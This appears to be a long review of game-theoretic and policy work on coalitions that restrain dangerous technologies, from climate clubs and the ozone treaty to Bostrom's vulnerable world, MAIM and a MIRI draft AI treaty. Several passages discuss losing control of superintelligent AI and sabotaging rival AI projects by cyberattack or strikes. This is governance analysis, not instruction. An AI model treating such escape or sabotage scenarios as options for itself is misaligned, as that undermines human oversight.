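*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) proposes the best-known scheme of this kind. Members agree on a minimum price for carbon dioxide emissions, say $25 a ton, and each decides how to apply it at home. They also charge a uniform tariff on everything they import from non-members. The tariff is meant to recruit members, so it doesn't have to match the carbon emitted in making each product. Nordhaus found that tariffs based on carbon content do little to recruit members, partly because many emissions come from producing things that countries hardly export. The United States, for example, exports less than 1% of its electricity.

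He tried 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff in a model of 15 regions. By his strict definition, a club was stable only if no group of regions could gain by changing sides together. All but six of the combinations still produced a stable club, though no region joined without a tariff.

| Target carbon price per ton | Cut in emissions if all join | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | A 3% tariff secures all the possible gains |
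| $25 | 18% | A 3% tariff secures all the possible gains |
| $50 | 36% | A 5% tariff secures nearly all of them |
| $100 | 72% | Some regions stay out even at 10% |

With a target carbon price of $100, cutting emissions is so expensive that most regions prefer to pay the tariff. Few countries are then left to charge it, which makes staying out even cheaper. At medium tariffs, the average carbon price across the world is lower than it would be with a $50 target, so a club that sets a stricter requirement can end up with less caution overall.

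Nordhaus calculates what the United States would gain or lose by joining a coalition with a $25 carbon price after all the other high-income countries have joined. Without a tariff, joining would cost it $8.2 billion a year. With a 4% tariff, it would gain $44.1 billion. But $36.7 billion of the difference comes from taxing imports from countries still outside, and that income would vanish if everyone joined. The last country to join would gain only an escape from the tariff, which for the United States would be worth about $10 billion a year if everyone else charged 2%.

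In this model, a small tariff makes the countries that impose it richer, unlike most sanctions, so they have no reason not to impose it. That depends on outsiders not retaliating, and Nordhaus would amend international trade law to allow the tariffs and prohibit retaliation. Dutta and Mateen are more doubtful, noting that European plans to charge for carbon at the border have drawn threats of retaliation and that economic models disagree on whether a tariff helps or harms the country that imposes it.

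### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which controls chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, bars members from trading these chemicals with non-members. Members also threatened to ban imports of products made with the chemicals. Barrett thinks countries joined because of this threat. It was credible because restricting trade was in the members' own interest. They expected production to move to countries outside the treaty otherwise, which would have cost them business and left the ozone layer in danger. When Russia threatened not to comply, the other members' hint that they would restrict its trade was enough to make it comply. Members never had to ban products made with the chemicals.

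The treaty also gave poorer countries ten more years to comply, and rich countries paid for a fund that covered the poorer countries' costs. China and India joined only after the rich countries agreed to create the fund in 1990, which suggests money mattered at least as much as the threat. Barrett gives the fund a smaller role. He thinks payments by themselves barely change how much cooperation countries can enforce. The fund extended the treaty to poorer countries, but that replaced the problem of getting rich countries to cut their emissions with the problem of getting them to pay. He also thinks the payments made it fair to threaten poorer countries with sanctions.

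Countries might also have signed the Montreal Protocol because it required little that they wouldn't have done anyway. Some scholars explain the good record of compliance with treaties in general this way. Compliance with Montreal has been good too, despite the illegal production of CFC-11 that scientists detected in 2018. But the treaty combined trade restrictions with payments, so its success can't show whether either would have been enough alone.

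Barrett doubts that the same approach would work for climate change, because making almost anything releases greenhouse gases, so the restrictions would have to cover most of world trade. A dangerous technology that depends on a few specialised products would be closer to the ozone case.

### Paying countries to join

A coalition could use payments instead of penalties. In the ten-state example, nine members could pay the tenth 0.7 to take the precaution, which is worth 2.7 to them together. But the tenth would then have 2.7 and the members about 1.9 each, so every member would rather be the one that gets paid.

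Nordhaus leaves payments out of his club because members could also fight over them. Suppose three countries gain 300 by cooperating, and any two of them can decide how to divide it. If they start with an equal split, two of them can take 110 each and leave 80 for the third. The third can then offer one of them more than 110 to switch sides. Whatever the division, some pair can gain by changing it.

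Dutta and Mateen get better results by adding payments to the standard model. If club members can pay outsiders to cut their emissions, about half of all countries join. With ten countries, total cuts rise from 16 units to 55, and every country is better off. If every country can pay every other, there is an equilibrium in which all ten join and make the full 100 units of cuts. They assume that club members act as one and that countries deliver the payments they announce. But they cite a report that the Green Climate Fund had received only $9.3 billion by October 2023, when estimates of the need ran to trillions.

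Paying defectors to stop could also encourage others to start dangerous programmes so that they would be paid to end them. A coalition can reduce that danger by paying cautious countries too, but then it needs much more money.

### Sharing benefits and withholding inputs

Safety from a shared disaster also reaches outsiders, so it can't serve as the reward for membership. The most useful reward is one the coalition can withhold from outsiders but extend cheaply to another member. Access to a safely developed technology might qualify. Once a coalition has built an AI system that helps to discover medicines, letting one more country use it costs far less than building it did. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 made a similar bargain with states that gave up the option of nuclear weapons, promising them access to civilian nuclear technology.

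A coalition can reserve rewards for its members only while it controls the technology. Plan A would publish most AI research, so outsiders could read it without joining. The rewards also have to be better than what a defector could build for itself, which is difficult for a coalition that has chosen to develop AI slowly.

Withholding inputs reduces what a defector can build. For AI, the obvious input to withhold is advanced chips, because few companies can make them. In October 2022, the United States restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them.

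Among the ten groups, a lone defector that adds 0.2% to the yearly risk benefits only if defecting raises its income by more than 4% (0.2% divided by the 5% discount rate), and the actual gain is 10%. If a chip shortage cut the gain below 4% and left the risk unchanged, the group would do better to be cautious. But the shortage might instead halve the size of the programme, and with it both the gain, to 5%, and the added risk, to 0.1%. The group would then need a gain of only 2%, so it would continue.

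Chip companies also lose sales when chips are withheld, and they are likely to lobby for exemptions. The outsider has a strong reason to develop its own supply. Once it succeeds, the coalition can no longer use chips as a reward or a penalty.

### What a risk of collapse does to coalition size

A coalition may need no extra penalty for leaving if leaving could cause a disaster. Walker, Weikard and Richter tested this idea in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Fish Pact under Endogenous Risk*, using a model of nations that share a fishery. The fewer fish the nations leave in the sea, the more likely the stock is to collapse permanently. In the main version of the model, the chance of collapse in each period is 2% if they leave half of what the sea can support, and 10% if they leave a tenth.

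When one nation abandons the agreement and fishes more, the risk rises for everyone. If the species grows slowly, waiting for a bigger catch is no longer worth the risk, and the nations fish the stock out, so the nation that left also loses the fishery. An agreement that includes every nation can therefore be stable with any number of members, without payments or trade penalties.

This hopeful result no longer holds once the model includes what the nations catch while emptying the sea of fish. An agreement among all the nations is then stable only if there are two of them, they are patient enough, and the fish grow slowly enough. Similarly, a group that adopts a risky technology benefits from it until the disaster comes, which may take centuries if the yearly risk is small.

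Heijnen and Dam (2018), in *Catastrophe and Cooperation*, found more room for agreement among countries that would suffer unequally. In their example, a climate catastrophe would permanently destroy between 5% and 20% of output in each of five countries. Each can spend some output on lowering the chance of catastrophe. If one breaks the agreement, they all go back to spending only what suits them individually.

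| | No agreement | Best agreement all will keep | Best for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least exposed country spends | 0% | 0.7% | 2.2% |
| Most exposed country spends | 4.4% | 4.2% | 2.2% |
| Chance of catastrophe each period | 14.9% | 7.4% | 7.4% |

Equal contributions would be best for the group as a whole, but they would leave the two least exposed countries worse off than having no agreement. Those countries will join only if they contribute less, and an unequal agreement still provides almost as much safety. This suggests that in a coalition whose members differ in how much they fear a technology, those who fear it most should contribute the most.

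Players in ordinary repeated games can usually sustain cooperation if they are patient enough. An irreversible catastrophe changes that, because other countries can punish a defector only before the catastrophe, and a very patient country cares mostly about the time afterwards. In the five-country example, though, this becomes a problem only if countries discount the future by less than 0.004% per period.

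Agreement is easier in the example because the chance of catastrophe is 90% in any period when nobody spends anything, and because the countries can believably threaten to abandon the agreement for good. Neither feature is likely to carry over to a small yearly risk. Barrett objects to such threats because countries may prefer to renegotiate after a breach rather than abandon the agreement, and a country that expects this has less to fear from breaking it. With three or more countries, full cooperation may then be impossible.

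### The free driver

Unlike a free rider, who leaves the work to others, a free driver does something cheap that affects everyone, whether they want it or not. The standard example is solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, most likely with sulphur particles released high in the atmosphere. A single country could probably afford it, but unexpected side effects could harm all the others. The builder of a dangerous technology poses a similar problem, because the coalition has to stop the builder from acting and can't compensate by doing more itself.

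Finus and Furini's *Global Climate Governance in the Light of Geoengineering* reviews several proposed solutions. One, suggested by the economist Martin Weitzman in 2015, is for countries to set the amount of geoengineering by supermajority vote. For example, suppose ten countries want 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 units of cooling. Without a rule, the country that wants 10 units supplies them. If each additional unit needs eight votes, cooling stops at 3 units, because only seven countries want a fourth. Finus and Furini object that Weitzman doesn't explain how countries would come to accept the rule, or what they could do about a country that refused. A vote that bound countries without their consent would amount to the kind of central authority the coalition has given up.

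Katharine Ricke and colleagues modelled a coalition that alone decides how much geoengineering to do. In their model, every country wants to join because outsiders have no say. But they assumed that outsiders won't act on their own. Finus and Furini point out that this assumption excludes the free driver.

In a model by Daniel Heyen and colleagues, countries can cancel out each other's geoengineering, for instance by warming the planet again. This stops the free driver from imposing its choice and leads to either an agreement or an escalating contest of cooling and warming. Finus and Furini find these scenarios far-fetched. Most dangerous technologies also have no such remedy; for example, nobody can cancel out an escaped pathogen by releasing another.

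Finus and Furini ask whether the prospect of geoengineering could hold together a treaty on cutting emissions. In their model, a country wants to use geoengineering only if the others have cut emissions too little. Leaving the treaty can therefore lead to geoengineering, which does damage d to every country except the one that uses it. In an example with ten countries and numbers that satisfy the model's conditions, a full treaty is worth 0.55 to each country. If one leaves and some country then uses geoengineering, the one that left can expect 0.95 − 0.9d, so it stays in the treaty if d is above about 0.45.

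But if d is above about 0.57, the other nine would rather make extra cuts themselves than let anyone use geoengineering. A country can then leave the treaty and still benefit from their cuts. The treaty is safe only when the side effects are bad enough to deter a country from leaving, but not so bad that the rest would make extra cuts to prevent them. A cautious coalition faces the same difficulty if others know that its members fear a disaster enough to make up for any defection.

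### When exclusion becomes coercion

Refusing to trade can leave an outsider with little real choice, even though it isn't war. One way to judge a penalty is to compare it with the harm the outsider causes. In the ten-state example, a state that stays out deprives the others of 2.7 and loses 0.7 to the penalty. Nordhaus estimated that if the United States stayed out of a $25 club, it would cause $16 billion a year of damage abroad, while a 2% tariff would cost it $10 billion. Both penalties are smaller than the harm, so they resemble a charge for pollution.

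It also matters whether the club leaves outsiders worse off than having no club. The outsider that pays 0.7 still gets 2.0, and would get nothing if nobody acted. In Nordhaus's simulations, however, regions did worse than they would have with no club in 12% of cases. South Africa and the Eurasian region lost most often, because their economies depend heavily on carbon and they had to choose between expensive cuts and tariffs.

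Barrett thinks sanctions are acceptable only against free riders, not against countries that have no interest in the protection. Every country has an interest in avoiding extinction, but a poor one may reasonably care more about growing quickly now than about a 0.2% yearly risk. Compensation would answer part of its complaint, but would not justify withholding food or medicine from people who have no control over their government's programme. Barrett (2008) adds in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that trade restrictions strong enough to work may lack legitimacy as well as credibility.

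### A defector that doesn't need the club

Exclusion works only if members have something the defector needs. If one of ten groups defected and gained 10% of a normal yearly income, the other nine would have to take away 6% to deter it, leaving a gain of 4% to weigh against the added risk. If a technology raised the defector's income by 50% instead, the penalty would have to be 46%. By comparison, a 2% tariff would cost the United States $10 billion, which was less than 0.1% of its national income in 2011.

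The actors best able to build a dangerous technology are often the ones that depend least on others, because they have large home markets and make many of their own inputs. If the technology makes them grow faster, they will need the coalition less every year. A penalty that would have stopped a programme at the start may be too small to stop it ten years later. The coalition could still offer a share of its gains, but the defector would have good reason to hold out for more as its programme succeeded.

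## The view that only force or a central authority can enforce caution

A defector that needs nothing from the coalition can ignore its trade penalties. Some writers conclude that a coalition must be able to stop a defector against its will, either by attacking its programme or by putting everyone under an authority that can forbid such programmes. Their argument depends largely on how many actors would otherwise have to hold back voluntarily.

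### The problem of numbers

If 20 actors can each build a dangerous technology, and each has a 5% chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Persuading half of them to give it up for good only lowers this to 40%. To get it below 10%, the coalition would have to win over 18 of the 20 completely, or cut every actor's chance of going ahead to about 0.5%. Trade penalties and inspections can make defection less likely, but to keep the overall risk low they would have to make every actor almost certain to hold back.

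The calculation assumes that the actors decide independently, which they may not do if they watch each other. The argument also depends on how much harm one defector can do. If a defector adds only 0.2% to the yearly risk, the coalition has time to persuade it to stop. The argument is much stronger for a technology that would probably cause the disaster as soon as anyone built it.

Caution can fail even when no actor is selfish. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine 20 nations that could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide against it, but one thinks the benefits exceed the costs and goes ahead. All 20 might want only what is best for the world, but each judges with some error, and the unilateralist's curse is that the most optimistic one decides for all.

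In their model, each actor's estimate of a project's value is the true value plus a random error. If the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, each actor has a 16% chance (p) of mistaking the project for a good one. The chance that at least one of N actors does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is about 50% with four actors, 58% with five and 97% with 20.

Several remedies work without a central authority. The actors can pool their evidence, and each can reason that if it is the only one in favour, it is probably the one making the mistake. In one version of the model, each of four actors should go ahead only if its estimate of the project's value is above 1, instead of above 0. By the same formula, this lowers the chance that they launch a bad project from 50% to 9%. Majority voting does even better, lowering the chance of a wrong launch among five actors from 58% to 3%.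 Letting one of the five decide for everybody would lower it only to 16%.

In 1974, American microbiologists similarly agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they had discussed its safety. The moratorium held until the next February, when the Asilomar conference produced guidelines for resuming the work.

Those who favour force or central authority can reply that these remedies bind only the people who accept them. Bostrom and colleagues discuss a case in which four of five nations agree to follow a majority vote, while the fifth wants to take part but intends to go ahead whatever the result. Voting settles an honest disagreement, but it won't stop an actor that knows the danger and wants the income. The curse also works in reverse. If punishing a defector requires everyone's consent, the member most reluctant to punish decides for all, and the coalition may never act.

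### A vulnerable world

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey. A black ball would be a technology that destroys, by default, the civilization that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. He hypothesizes that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or the loss of more than half its economic output for over a decade.

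The semi-anarchic condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everybody condemns.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

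Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

One of his examples resembles the problem of accepting a small risk of catastrophe. Suppose the Manhattan Project scientists had calculated a 1% chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere and end all life, and had needed ten more years to find out whether it would. They would have wanted to wait, but they would also have feared that Hitler wouldn't, and might have decided to test the bomb anyway.

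Another kind of vulnerability involves many actors who each do a little damage. Bostrom guesses that a gain of less than 1% of income might tempt half the world's population into an act that would ruin civilization if that many people did it. If people became so much more altruistic that tempting half of them took 2%, the change would help only when the gain was between 1% and 2%. The ten groups in the earlier example were tempted by a gain of 10%.

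Bostrom proposes two general remedies. The first is preventive policing, which would let states intercept anyone who began preparing an act of mass destruction. In his most extreme illustration, everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious behaviour, and officers check what it flags. At $140 per person per year, this would cost less than 1% of the world's output. But policing restrains individuals, and Bostrom thinks it might make conflict between states worse. The second remedy, which would restrain states, is global governance strong enough to ban a technology and enforce the ban. As far as his argument goes, a single superpower could provide this if it were dominant enough to impose a scheme on everyone else in an emergency.

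Bostrom doubts that waiting until a black ball appears would leave enough time to act. A surveillance system or a global institution would take years to build, and there might be only days to respond to a new danger. During the Cold War, both sides accepted that nuclear war was a real danger, yet decades of effort brought only limited disarmament.

A tyrant could also use a system built for emergencies, a risk Bostrom calls "turnkey totalitarianism". He suggests requiring several independent bodies to approve any use of the system. He adds that a careful system built in calm times might forestall a worse one built in a panic, and that some added risk of tyranny might be worth accepting. He leaves open whether the world should move toward such a system at all.

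### When the authority itself goes wrong

An authority with no superior or equal would be a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and has effective control over the main features of its territory, including taxes and borders. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. Any of these would be able to solve global coordination problems, such as arms races.

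The main drawback is that if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilization goes bad with it. When one country among many adopts a ruinous system, its people can leave, its competitors can overtake it, and its reformers can point to somewhere better. A singleton would have no rivals to provide these checks, and surveillance might even let it last forever. Bostrom replies that a good singleton could maintain a variety of societies within it, but this relies on the singleton being good. Others have accepted the same tradeoff with misgivings, including the philosopher Carlsmith, who concluded that the best futures would probably need a good deal of constraint on competition.

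Suppose people consider permanent tyranny as bad as the catastrophe. A central authority then reduces the overall danger only if its yearly chance of becoming such a tyranny is lower than the yearly risk it removes. For example, if ten defectors together create a 2% yearly risk, an authority that removes it but has a 0.5% chance each year of falling permanently into the hands of a tyrant lowers the chance of either disaster within a century from 87% to 39%. If there is only one defector, adding 0.2% a year, the same authority raises the chance from 18% to 39%. This standard is hard to meet when the yearly risk is small, and no government has operated on a global scale for long enough to show whether it could meet it.

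How the authority is created also matters. Bostrom notes that creating a singleton by force would bring losses and risks if others had enough power to resist. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed that the United States win the race to superintelligence and then oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung object that this plan assumes China would let it happen without starting a preventive war, and would then accept American terms or be disarmed with tolerable losses. They add that an American monopoly could empower a dictator inside the United States.

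### Deterrence by sabotage

Without a central authority, countries could still use force to enforce caution. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect countries to break any AI treaty not backed by the threat of force. Militaries want the capabilities that a moratorium would forbid, and each side would suspect the other of carrying on in secret. Hendrycks and his co-authors also fear that a race could push officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. By comparison, when Manhattan Project scientists worried about igniting the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk at three in a million.

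Their alternative is mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to build superintelligence, its rivals have reason to stop it, because losing control of the system would endanger everybody and keeping control would let that state dominate the others. Rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished, and knowing this, no state would start. The responses escalate from spying to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and finally wider hostilities.

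MAIM avoids a weakness of conditional restraint, because sabotage removes a dangerous programme instead of adding another. It also works against a defector that needs no trade. States fear a rival's success as well as its failure, so they might sabotage a project even if they thought the risk of an accident was small. But they would then be acting to protect the balance of power, so they would have less reason to stop a dangerous project that threatened nobody's position, or one of their own.

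Hendrycks and colleagues think this deterrent already exists, because large data centres are hard to defend. Burying one would take three to five times as long as building it above ground, and the project would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. They propose that states agree not to fortify data centres, much as the superpowers limited missile defences in 1972. (Plan A relies on a similar vulnerability by placing each country's data centres within the other's reach.) Hendrycks and colleagues see MAIM as a temporary stalemate, during which states could negotiate a slow, jointly supervised path to superintelligence and share its benefits.

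States have sabotaged each other's weapons programmes. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work, cyberattacks by the United States and Israel on Iran's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. In each case, though, the attacker was already at war with the target or was much stronger than it.

The attack might start a war as terrible as the catastrophe it was meant to prevent. If a programme adds 0.2% a year to the risk of catastrophe, a strike that sets it back ten years removes about 2% of risk. The strike makes the world safer only if its chance of starting an equally terrible war is below 2%, and few people would be that confident about attacking a nuclear power. If the programme had a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe, even a dangerous strike might be worth it. On grounds of safety alone, force makes most sense against large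 and imminent dangers.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that either superpower would go to war over a rival's AI programme while the work still looked harmless. Superintelligence sounds like science fiction to many policymakers, and it isn't clear that cyberattacks would be enough to stop a programme. But Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and think a state might take that risk again if it could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. If states carried out their threats only in the last weeks before a decisive breakthrough, they would have very little room for error.

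Hendrycks and colleagues reply that physical attacks would probably be unnecessary because cyberattacks could be enough, and that clear rules about each step would keep a dispute from escalating. They also propose building data centres far from cities. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), object to depending on the lower steps because, if companies became good at resisting cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain.

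Deterrence also requires states to know what their rivals are doing. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* treats this knowledge and each side's ability to carry out sabotage as conditions of stability. But it is hard to tell when a rival has crossed a red line in AI. Inspectors can count missiles, but Rendall and colleagues note that AI capabilities are hard to count and often assessed wrongly. The same data centre might serve customers one month and train a dangerous system the next.

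The unilateralist's curse applies to attackers too. Under MAIM, a state can expect to lose its project if any rival considers the risk unacceptable. If five rivals each have an independent 5% chance of mistaking a harmless project for a dangerous one, the chance that at least one of them will see grounds to attack is 23%.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose reducing such mistakes through inspections, which states could use the threat of sabotage to demand. They suggest that AI systems might eventually carry out the inspections and report only whether a site was complying, without revealing its secrets. Until that works, the threat of sabotage gives a state reason both to admit inspectors and to keep them out, as happened in Iraq.

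### A treaty with force behind it

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, published a draft treaty that would set agreed rules for the use of force. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of AI training runs, ban research towards superintelligence, and track AI chips to check compliance. Members would first use trade restrictions and other economic pressure against a country that continued the restricted work. If that failed, they could sabotage its programme and, as a last resort, attack its facilities.

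Under MIRI's proposed treaty, members agree beforehand on what is forbidden, so a state is less likely to cross a line by accident than under MAIM. The treaty also gives peaceful measures a chance to work. MIRI includes force because, if a single superintelligence could kill everyone, a treaty that stops all but one country has failed. However, a treaty cannot make it safe to attack a nuclear power, and the threat of force would be least credible against the countries most able to build superintelligence.

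A coalition that has renounced war can accept the draft's provisions for economic pressure, but not those for sabotage. If it goes as far as sabotage, it also gives up the advantage a peaceful coalition has in getting its inspectors admitted. With less access, its members would see less and might have to use force more often.

### Covert action and false assurances

Secrecy seems to offer the benefits of force without war. A state that doesn't know a rival has sabotaged its programme won't retaliate. Hendrycks and colleagues favour covert methods partly because they cause less diplomatic damage. A coalition might also falsely deny interfering, or claim to have stopped its own programme while keeping a hidden one as insurance.

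Secret sabotage can delay a programme, but it can't deter one, because nobody is put off by a danger they don't know about. MAIM depends on each side knowing that the other is ready to act. Secret sabotage can also make war more likely. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that a rival had already compromised its systems, in which case both sides could expect to win.

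Once a state learns that a rival uses sabotage, it will suspect sabotage when something breaks. Suppose an AI project has a 10% chance each year of a serious failure from ordinary causes and a 2% chance of one caused by a rival. About one failure in six is then an attack. The state may respond to the other five as if they were attacks too, or shut out the foreign inspectors and researchers it blames for them.

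False assurances damage conditional restraint more directly, because they make honest promises harder to believe. Suppose one actor in ten is willing to stop. If only willing actors promise to stop, anyone who promises is willing. If half of the unwilling actors promise too, the chance that an actor who promises is willing is only 18%. If all of them do, it is 10%, the same as it would be without a promise.

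A coalition facing a small yearly risk of extinction has to be believed for decades, which makes a lie harder to justify than if the danger came from a single decision. In that case, preventing extinction might matter more than preserving trust. But if a lie has a 5% chance of being exposed each year, it is more likely than not to be exposed within 14 years. By then other members may have based their own plans on it, and an honest assurance from the same government will be harder to believe.

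### Which arrangements count as centralization

People who want stronger global institutions often want something much less sweeping than a world government. An arrangement counts as centralization if it can bind actors that never agreed to it.

| Arrangement | Whom it can bind | Centralization? |
|---|---|---|
| World government | Everyone | Yes |
| One superpower strong enough to dictate terms | Everyone | Yes |
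| A joint project that can shut down all its rivals | Everyone | Yes |
| A joint project without that power | Its members | No |
| Majority votes in a coalition that members can leave | Its members | No |
| An inspectorate that reports on states that admit it | States that admit it | No |
| A code that all adopt because outsiders do worse | Those who adopt it | No |

Bostrom would call the last of these a singleton if the code was detailed enough to coordinate the whole world. His term therefore covers more than central authorities. A trade club that everyone joined for its benefits might qualify, even if nobody was in charge.

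The Baruch Plan, which the United States proposed in 1946, would have placed atomic energy under an international authority, and no country could have vetoed the punishment of violators. This plan comes close to centralizing power within one field. Rendall and colleagues say that proposals for an international monopoly on advanced AI face some of the obstacles that have long held back international control of atomic energy. Hendrycks and colleagues class the Baruch Plan as a high-control approach. They class their own strategy as medium-control, along with two existing inspectorates, the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons.

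The United Nations Security Council is a central authority for most of the world. It can order sanctions or authorize force against almost any country without that country's consent. But each of its five permanent members can veto a decision, so the Council has no power over two of them, the United States and China, which lead in AI.

An inspectorate without an army is the easiest of these for a cautious coalition to accept. It can establish what a state is doing and tell the others, who decide how to respond. A bad inspectorate is also less dangerous than a bad world government, because members can stop believing its reports or withdraw. But it can't make anyone stop, and if its members respond to a reported violation with missiles, the arrangement still depends on war.

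## Does a greater danger make rivals more careful?

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, rivals slow down once the danger is large enough. In Tan's model, the size of the danger makes no difference to a player that expects its rival to go ahead anyway. Economists and biologists have tested how people behave in similar situations by having them play games for real money.

### The collective-risk game

Manfred Milinski and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, gave six students €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every student could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. They could not talk to each other or get their contributions back. If the account reached €120 by the end, an average of €20 each, they all kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they risked losing all of that money.

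| Chance of losing everything | Each player can expect, if nobody pays | Each keeps, if all pay €20 | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | €20 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | €20 | None of 10 |

More groups succeeded when the danger was greater, but the danger also changed whether safety was worth paying for. At a 10% risk, it wasn't worth €20 per player even for the group as a whole, since protection was worth at most €4 to each player. At 50%, the group could expect to end up with the same amount whether or not it paid. Only the 90% version tests whether fear gets people to do what is clearly in their joint interest, and half of the groups in that version failed.

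Barrett argues that the problem arose because players weren't allowed to communicate, and that a treaty could have solved it. Suppose five of the six players have signed a treaty and can commit themselves first. An outsider facing a 90% chance of losing €40 would pay up to €36 to prevent it, so the five can pay €84 between them and leave the outsider to pay the remaining €36. The outsider ends up with €4 instead of the €20 it would have as a member, so no member wants to leave. This works only if the outsider believes that the five won't make up the shortfall themselves.

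Players in these games learn within the hour whether they have escaped the disaster. The Max Planck Society's *People don't put a high value on climate protection* describes a later experiment by Milinski's team, in which people cooperated less when the reward for reaching the goal was a few weeks away, and less still when only future generations would benefit. That is discouraging for a coalition facing a small yearly risk, because most of the benefit of its caution is decades away.

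### Risk, group size and a critical mass

In *Risk of collective failure provides an escape from the tragedy of the commons*, Santos and Pacheco (2011) built an evolutionary version of the game, in which players copy whoever is doing better. Players meet in random groups of N. Cooperators pay a share c of their money and defectors pay nothing. If a group has fewer than M cooperators, there is a probability r that its members lose all the money they have left.

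A player's contribution changes the outcome only if exactly M − 1 of the others have contributed too. Cooperators therefore do better than defectors when:

r × (chance that exactly M − 1 of the other N − 1 players cooperate) > c

With groups of six, a target of three cooperators and a cost of 10%, this condition gives the following results for a large population:

| Risk if the group fails | Cooperation dies out if it starts below | Otherwise it settles at |
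|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12% of players | 74% |
| 50% | 20% | 63% |
| 30% | 34% | 46% |
| Below 29% | It always dies out | – |

A greater danger lowers the critical mass of cooperators needed for cooperation to spread and raises the share of players who end up cooperating. That share never reaches 100% in this model because, once most players cooperate, a defector's group will probably succeed without the defector's help. Santos and Pacheco find that in small populations where players sometimes make mistakes, chance alone can push cooperation past the critical mass. When the risk is high, a population of 50 spends most of its time with most players cooperating, regardless of how many cooperated at the start.

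Large groups do worse because each contribution is less likely to be decisive. If half the group must contribute at a cost of 10%, cooperation can survive when the risk is above 29% in groups of six, 42% in groups of 12 and 86% in groups of 48. Santos and Pacheco conclude that many local agreements may work better than a world summit. *Economic experiments support Ostrom's polycentric approach to mitigating climate change* describes a test with groups of nine people, some split into three subgroups of three, and favours the decentralised approach.

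However, each group in Santos and Pacheco's model faces its own disaster, so a group that meets its target is safe even if every other group fails. By contrast, countries that jointly give up research on dangerous pathogens are still exposed to an escape from a laboratory elsewhere.

Requiring only three cooperators out of six is also a lenient assumption. If one holdout can cause the disaster, everyone has to cooperate, and M equals N. Even when failure means certain loss, the critical mass then rises from 12% to 63% in groups of six, and to 77% in groups of ten. Above that level, cooperation spreads to everyone because nobody can free ride, but a coalition that starts below it will not reach it by imitation.

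### Not knowing how bad, and not knowing where

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, distinguished uncertainty about how much damage a disaster would do from uncertainty about how much people must do to avoid it. They put 400 students in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 20 poker chips for the group, ten at €0.10 and ten at €1. Every chip bought paid each group member €0.05, but if the group bought too few, each member lost about €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged a number of chips, but neither was binding.

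| Chips needed | Loss to each player | Groups that avoided the loss | Average chips bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 8 of 10 | 151 |
| 150 | Between €10 and €20 | 10 of 10 | 156 |
| Between 100 and 200 | €15 | None of 10 | 77 |
| Between 100 and 200 | Between €10 and €20 | None of 10 | 80 |

Cooperation collapsed when players were uncertain about the threshold, but not when they were uncertain about the damage. When players knew they needed 150 chips, a player asked for 15 could see that the last five would cost €5 and prevent a certain loss of €15. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip in that range lowered the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That was worth €0.15 to the buyer, plus the €0.05 that every chip paid, but most of those chips cost €1. Each chip was worth €2 to the ten players together, so the group would have gained from chips that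 individual players had no reason to buy.

Pledges also became less reliable. With an uncertain threshold and a known loss, players proposed an average of 166 chips, pledged 158 between them and bought 77. With a known threshold, 98% of players bought at least as many as they had pledged.

In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg tested how much uncertainty about the threshold makes cooperation break down. By their theory, players should cooperate if the range of possible thresholds is narrower than 15.8 chips. That figure is the €15 loss divided by €0.95, which is what an expensive chip costs the buyer after subtracting the buyer's return from it. When the threshold lay between 145 and 155 chips, four out of ten groups bought enough to be certain of avoiding the loss, and each of the others had at least a 30%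 chance of avoiding it. When the threshold lay between 140 and 160, every group suffered the loss.

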